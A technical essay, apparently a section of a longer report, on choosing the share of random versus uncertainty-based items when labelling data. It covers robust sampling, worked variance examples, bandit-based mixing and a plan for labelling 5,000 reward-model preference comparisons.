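The relative value v also changes during labelling. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) cites findings that uncertainty sampling can be substantially worse than random selection when there are few labels, presumably because the model's uncertainty estimates are still unreliable. The paper adds that the line between a low and a high budget varies by problem, so it is hard to know when to switch methods.

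Their own method shifts gradually from coverage to uncertainty. It chooses items that are close to many unlabelled ones, giving more weight to those the model is unsure about. When there are few labels, it adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy. A poor model is then about equally unsure of everything, so coverage decides which items to label. As labels accumulate, the method treats each one as covering a smaller area, until selection depends almost entirely on uncertainty. On several image collections, it matched or beat the best alternatives at nearly every labelling budget.

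*Adaptive Diversity-Uncertainty Active Learning with Redundancy Control for Bioacoustic Event Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a collection of bird recordings. A weight on uncertainty that rose during labelling did better than any of four fixed weights from 0 to 0.5. High fixed weights gave poor results early on, and results with a weight of zero stopped improving later.

*Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) uses another schedule. It starts with several rounds of exploration only, then alternates exploration phases of equal length with exploitation phases that keep getting longer. For example, if each exploration phase lasts one round and the exploitation phases last two, four and eight rounds, exploration falls from a third of the rounds in the first cycle to a ninth in the third.

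These three methods explore by using rules to pick varied or representative items, so their results don't give a figure for λ. The results do support a larger random share at the beginning than at the end.

### Calculating the share for an estimate

Li and colleagues developed a method, called robust sampling, that calculates the best random share from data. It was developed for estimating an average when labels are scarce but a model can predict every label. For example, a pollster might want to know what fraction of people approve of a politician but can afford to ask only some of them. A model predicts each person's answer from their age and other details.

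Let f be the prediction for a person, y the true answer (1 for approval, 0 for disapproval) and p the query probability. Anyone the pollster doesn't ask contributes f to the estimate. Anyone the pollster does ask contributes

f + (y − f)/p

The estimate is the average of all N contributions. Suppose the model gives someone an 80% chance of approving, but they disapprove, and p is 0.1. This person contributes 0.8 nine times in ten and 0.8 − 8 = −7.2 one time in ten, which averages to 0, the true answer. So the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, but a few large corrections can make any single estimate unreliable.

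The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × [variance of y + average of (y − f)² × (1/p − 1)]

The probability p of querying an item affects only one part of the estimate's variance, the average of e²/p, where e² is the model's expected squared error on that item. For a fixed budget, this average is lowest when p is proportional to e. A pollster should therefore be more likely to question people whose answers the model predicts less accurately, but nobody knows e beforehand.

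*Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, uses an estimate of the model's error in place of e. If that estimate is close to zero for an item with a large error, e²/p becomes very large. To prevent this, Zrnic and Candès mix the active rule with uniform sampling. They choose the share using past data if available. Without past data, they set it to 0.5 when items arrive one at a time. Li and colleagues calculate the share instead of using this default.

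### An example with two groups

Suppose a pool consists of two equal groups, and the budget covers 10% of it. The model's expected squared error is 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The active rule correctly favours group A but goes much too far, with query probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01. The part of the variance that depends on the rule is then

½ × 0.2/0.19 + ½ × 0.1/0.01 = 0.5 + 5.0 = 5.5

Nearly all of it comes from group B, where the model makes smaller errors but each label counts 100 times. Under uniform sampling, both probabilities are 0.1 and the total is 1.5.

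Li and colleagues consider several ways of moving from the active rule to uniform sampling, which they call paths. The linear path mixes in a random share by taking a weighted average of the two rules, so that p = (1 − λ) × active + λ × uniform. The geometric path multiplies the rules, making p proportional to active^(1 − ρ) × uniform^ρ, where ρ runs from 0 to 1, and rescales the result to fit the budget. The table shows the variance term along each path.

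| Distance towards uniform sampling (λ or ρ) | Linear path | Geometric path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.81 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lowest value on the linear path is 1.46, at a random share of about 81%. At that share, the query probabilities are 0.117 and 0.083, a ratio of 1.4 to 1, which matches the ratio of the model's typical errors. The active rule's ratio was 19 to 1. A 10% random share removes more than half of the excess variance but still leaves the estimate about twice as variable as it would be under uniform sampling.

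Mixing random sampling with the active rule can be worthwhile whichever of the two does better alone. On the linear path, the best random share is below 100% whenever the items that the active rule favours have larger squared errors than average. They do here, so a little active selection improves on uniform sampling, but only by 3%.

With two groups, both paths pass through the same combinations of probabilities at different speeds. With more groups, the combinations differ, especially for items that the active rule almost never selects. Suppose an item's chance under the active rule is a thousandth of its chance under uniform sampling. Halfway along the linear path, it has about half its uniform chance, while halfway along the geometric path it has about a thirtieth, before rescaling. An item with no chance under the active rule has none on the geometric path until the path reaches uniform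 sampling. The geometric path therefore doesn't limit under-representation as a random share does. Li and colleagues still recommend it as the default because it gave the most precise estimates in their tests.

### Choosing the mix from early labels

Finding the best point on a path requires estimates of the model's errors. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues begin with a burn-in period, in which people label every item that arrives, and these labels count towards the budget. The program uses them to train a second model that predicts the squared error, ê², for each remaining item. It then tries many values of ρ between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the lowest average of ê²/p. The variance has a single lowest point on each of the paths they study, so a simple search finds it.

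This fails in an important case. In the two-group example, suppose the program estimates the model's typical errors as 0.57 in group A and 0.03 in group B, but the true values are 0.45 and 0.32. It sets the query probabilities in proportion to its estimates, which gives 0.19 and 0.01. If it then uses the same estimates to choose the random share, it will always choose zero, because the active rule is the best one if the estimates are right, and the program has no other information to show that they are wrong.

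Li and colleagues solve this by allowing for errors in the estimates. For each value of ρ, the program finds the errors that would do the most damage, up to a set total size, and then picks the ρ for which this worst case is least bad. With their standard way of measuring size, it minimises

average of ê²/p + a × √(average of 1/p²)

where a is the allowance, a limit on the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimates of squared error. The second term grows quickly when some query probabilities are very small, so a larger allowance pushes the rule towards uniform sampling.

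The next table applies this to the two groups, using the linear path.

| Allowance (a) | Random share chosen | True variance term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 1.48 |

The estimates of squared error are wrong by about 0.11, but an allowance of less than half that removes almost all of the damage. With an allowance of 0.1, the rule does slightly better than uniform sampling. In practice, the developer also has to choose the allowance. Li and colleagues choose it by cross-validation on the early labels, and warn that a poor choice can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

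Their main theorem states that if the chosen ρ approaches the best one as the data grow, the variance approaches a value no higher than that of either the active rule or uniform sampling. Neither random items nor importance weights alone guarantee doing at least as well as uniform sampling. But the theorem only describes what happens as the data grow without limit, so the evidence for any particular budget has to come from experiments. It also assumes that the program eventually finds the best ρ, which generally requires its error estimates to become accurate.

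### How well it worked

Li and colleagues tested the method on a survey taken after the 2020 American presidential election, estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. The active rule was much less precise than uniform sampling when there were few burn-in labels for estimating the model's errors, but it gradually overtook uniform sampling as the burn-in period grew. Robust sampling was never worse than either, and its rule moved away from uniform sampling as the error estimates improved.

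The results were similar for California census data, which the team used to estimate how income changes with age. The team also used GPT-4o's predictions and stated confidence to estimate the political bias of news articles, the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, and the amount of misinformation in headlines. Language models are often overconfident, which gave some items tiny query probabilities and made the active rule unreliable. On these tasks, robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes much better than both.

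In a simulation, the program underestimated the model's errors in one region and overestimated them elsewhere. With a budget of 1,400 labels, the active rule had an effective sample size of 1,213, or 13% less than uniform sampling. Robust sampling raised it to 1,491, or 6.5% more than uniform sampling, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the active rule's loss.

Later work suggests that active selection often adds little to such estimates. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the code from *Active Statistical Inference* on the election survey with different random shares. Labelling only random items gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the default share of 0.5. They found the same or nearly equal results on politeness data, wine ratings and artificial data.

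They also designed a rule that adjusts the query probability over time without using the current item. The probability soon settled at a constant, which amounts to uniform sampling, and the rule matched the half-and-half mixture on all four data sets. Both did better than uniform sampling with a model that was never retrained on the new labels. The gain therefore seems to have come mainly from retraining the model rather than from choosing whom to ask.

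A better selection rule needs less random sampling. Ma and Candès found a median best random share of 0.75 for ordinary uncertainty sampling. They ran the same test with OPAL, their own method, which learns from data how steeply the query probability should rise with uncertainty. The median fell to 0.05, and the best share was at most 0.1 for 17 of the 20 budgets. They tuned the share on a labelled pilot sample and warn that a small or unrepresentative pilot can give a share that doesn't suit the full data.

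### Why these shares do not carry over to training

All of these methods estimate averages, odds ratios or the coefficients of simple statistical models. A reward model has to predict people's preferences on new comparisons, and the variance formula doesn't measure how well it will do that. No known equivalent of e² gives the value of a label for a large network, so a developer can't calculate the best random share for training in the same way. The guarantee of doing no worse than uniform sampling doesn't apply to training either.

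The large random shares in this research, 50% to 80%, also have a cause that is mostly absent from training. An estimate weights each label by the inverse of its query probability, so a label with a probability of 0.01 counts 100 times, and very small probabilities can make the estimate very inaccurate. Developers usually train large networks without weighting labels this way, so a rarely chosen item counts only once. These shares are therefore poor guides to the share for training data. Robust sampling suits the narrower task of measuring a finished reward model, for example by estimating how often it agrees with people.

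### Learning the mix by trial

For training, a program can instead try different mixtures and keep those that seem to work. EG-Active, the method by Bouneffouf, does this with a technique called exponentiated gradient. It keeps a weight for each candidate share, draws one share each round, and then multiplies the weight of the share it used by

e^(τr/p)

where p is here the probability with which the program drew that share, τ sets the speed of learning, and r is the reward. (The full rule has two smoothing terms, which keep every share in use.) The reward is the angle between the model's predictions before and after the label, scaled so that a right angle counts as 1.

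For example, suppose the candidate shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, each with a probability of one third. The program draws 0.3, the label earns a reward of 0.2, and τ is 0.1. The weight for 0.3 then rises by 6%, and its probability rises from 33.3% to 34.7%. Small steps are sensible because a single label gives little evidence about a share. Given the same random number, shares of 0.1 and 0.3 lead to the same choice between a random and an uncertain item in 80% of rounds.

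*Active Learning by Learning* (Hsu and Lin, 2015) rewards accuracy instead of changes in the predictions. It treats choosing a selection rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In the experiments, the rules were random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two that also consider how representative an item is. The program more often chooses rules that have done well, but every rule keeps a minimum chance of being chosen.

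The reward is the classifier's accuracy on the items selected so far, with importance weights to correct for how the program selected them. Random sampling is among the options partly because it gives every item in the pool some chance of selection, which the weights require. It can pick an item that already has a label, and the program then reuses that label without requesting a new one. Random sampling also provides a fallback if the other rules fail.

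The weighted accuracy is right on average for a classifier fixed in advance, but Hsu and Lin apply it to a classifier trained on the same items, so it can overstate that classifier's accuracy. It is also noisy at first. If random sampling has a 10% chance of being the chosen rule, an item that only random sampling would pick counts ten times as much as it would under uniform sampling, so a few such items can decide which rule looks best.

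They tested the method on six small data sets, starting from one label per class and averaging over ten runs. At seven points during labelling on each data set, they ranked the four rules by accuracy and compared each with the combined method, which gave 42 comparisons per rank.

| Compared with | Combined method better | No clear difference | Combined method worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 3 | 37 | 2 |
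| Second | 6 | 35 | 1 |
| Third | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Worst | 25 | 17 | 0 |

The combined method was rarely worse than the best single rule, which the developer couldn't have identified in advance. But ten runs may be too few to detect real differences in many of the ties. Hsu and Lin also tried fixed mixtures of two rules. The best ratio was 6 to 4 on one data set and 4 to 6 on another. On the first data set, one rule was the worst choice early on but later overtook an even mixture. These experiments mixed two selection rules, so they don't show how much of the budget to use on random items.

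The main weakness of learning by trial is that the program has to measure its own progress. *Discovering General-Purpose Active Learning Strategies* (2018) points out that success depends critically on estimating performance from scarce labels. A rule's early results can also be a poor guide to its later value, because rewards generally change over time, as *CAAL* (2026) notes. Its bandit method takes the current state of labelling into account when predicting each rule's reward.

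Simpler decisions have the same problem. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce SelectAL, a method that retrains the model many times to decide whether the budget is low or high. Their versions produced very inconsistent decisions and performed much worse than the original paper reported. SelectAL also needs many labels for validation, which a developer on a small budget can't easily spare. With a few thousand labels, a developer probably can't fine-tune the random share but may be able to tell when it is badly wrong.

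### A worked plan for 5,000 comparisons

A developer might set the random share for a reward model as follows. The thresholds are invented, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole. The developer can afford to label 5,000 preference comparisons from a much larger pool, and does so in ten rounds of 500.

**Round 1 is entirely random.** The model has no useful uncertainty estimates yet, so choosing at random loses little. The 500 random items have a 99% chance of including at least one from any given region that holds 1% of the pool. Because all the labeled items were chosen at random, cross-validation gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy, to within about 4 points.

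**In later rounds, the random share depends on what the developer needs to measure.** Suppose the developer wants to know by the end of round 5 whether the model's confident predictions are wrong much more often than its probabilities imply. This takes about 80 random items on which the model is over 90% sure. If the model is that sure about 40% of the pool, the developer needs 200 random items, or 50 in each of rounds 2 to 5. That is 10% of the 500 labels in each round, and the other 450 go to uncertain items. The current model predicts each random item's label before training on it, and the program records every query probability.

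If the developer keeps this share to the end, 950 of the 5,000 labels (19%) are random. The developer would need the first 500 anyway as a seed set. At v = 2.6, the other 450 reduce the total yield by about 6%.

**The developer can use two checks to adjust the random share.** The first, done after round 2, compares random and uncertain labels as training data. The developer divides the 500 labels from round 1 into five groups and sets one aside for testing. One model trains on the other 400 labels, and a second trains on 200 of those plus 200 uncertain labels from round 2. The developer repeats this until each group has served as the test set, then compares the two models' accuracy. If exactly one model is correct on 100 of the 500 items, the difference has an interval of about ±4 points. This check can show that uncertain labels are clearly worse than random ones, but not how large v is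 if they are better. The result also applies only to small training sets, so the developer should repeat the check later if the random labels do better.

The second check takes place after round 5. Suppose the model's probabilities imply three errors among its 80 confident predictions. If the probabilities are right, eight or more errors would occur in only about one in 80 such checks, so eight is a reasonable threshold. With that threshold, the check will detect a true error rate four times the implied one about 90% of the time, but will detect a doubled rate only about 25% of the time.

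| Result | Random items in the next round of 500 |
|---|---|
| No problem found in round 2 | 50 |
| The model with only random labels is more than 4 points better | 500, then repeat the comparison |
| Eight or more confident errors, and most remain after relabelling | 100, plus extra labels for any kind of item that stands out |
| Fewer than eight confident errors after round 5 | 50, or 25 if labels are very scarce |
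| The pool gains responses from a newly trained chatbot | 200, drawn from the new responses |

How much to increase the random share depends on the problem. Poor labels on uncertain items justify a round without uncertainty sampling, while confident model errors in a few regions justify a smaller increase in random items. When a new chatbot changes the pool, the earlier measurements no longer apply, and 200 random items are enough to repeat the second check immediately.

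Going from 50 to 25 random items in each of the last five rounds frees 125 labels for uncertainty sampling, but at v = 2.6 this raises the total yield by less than 2%. It also halves the developer's information about any new problem, so keeping 50 is usually the better choice.

The same reasoning gives different shares for other budgets. With 50,000 labels, 950 random ones would be only 2% of the total. The developer could label 3,000 random items, a share of 6%, and have a 95% chance of including at least one from a region that holds 0.1% of the pool. With 1,000 labels, the random first round and the 200 items for the second check would use 70% of the budget, so the developer might reasonably choose all the items at random.
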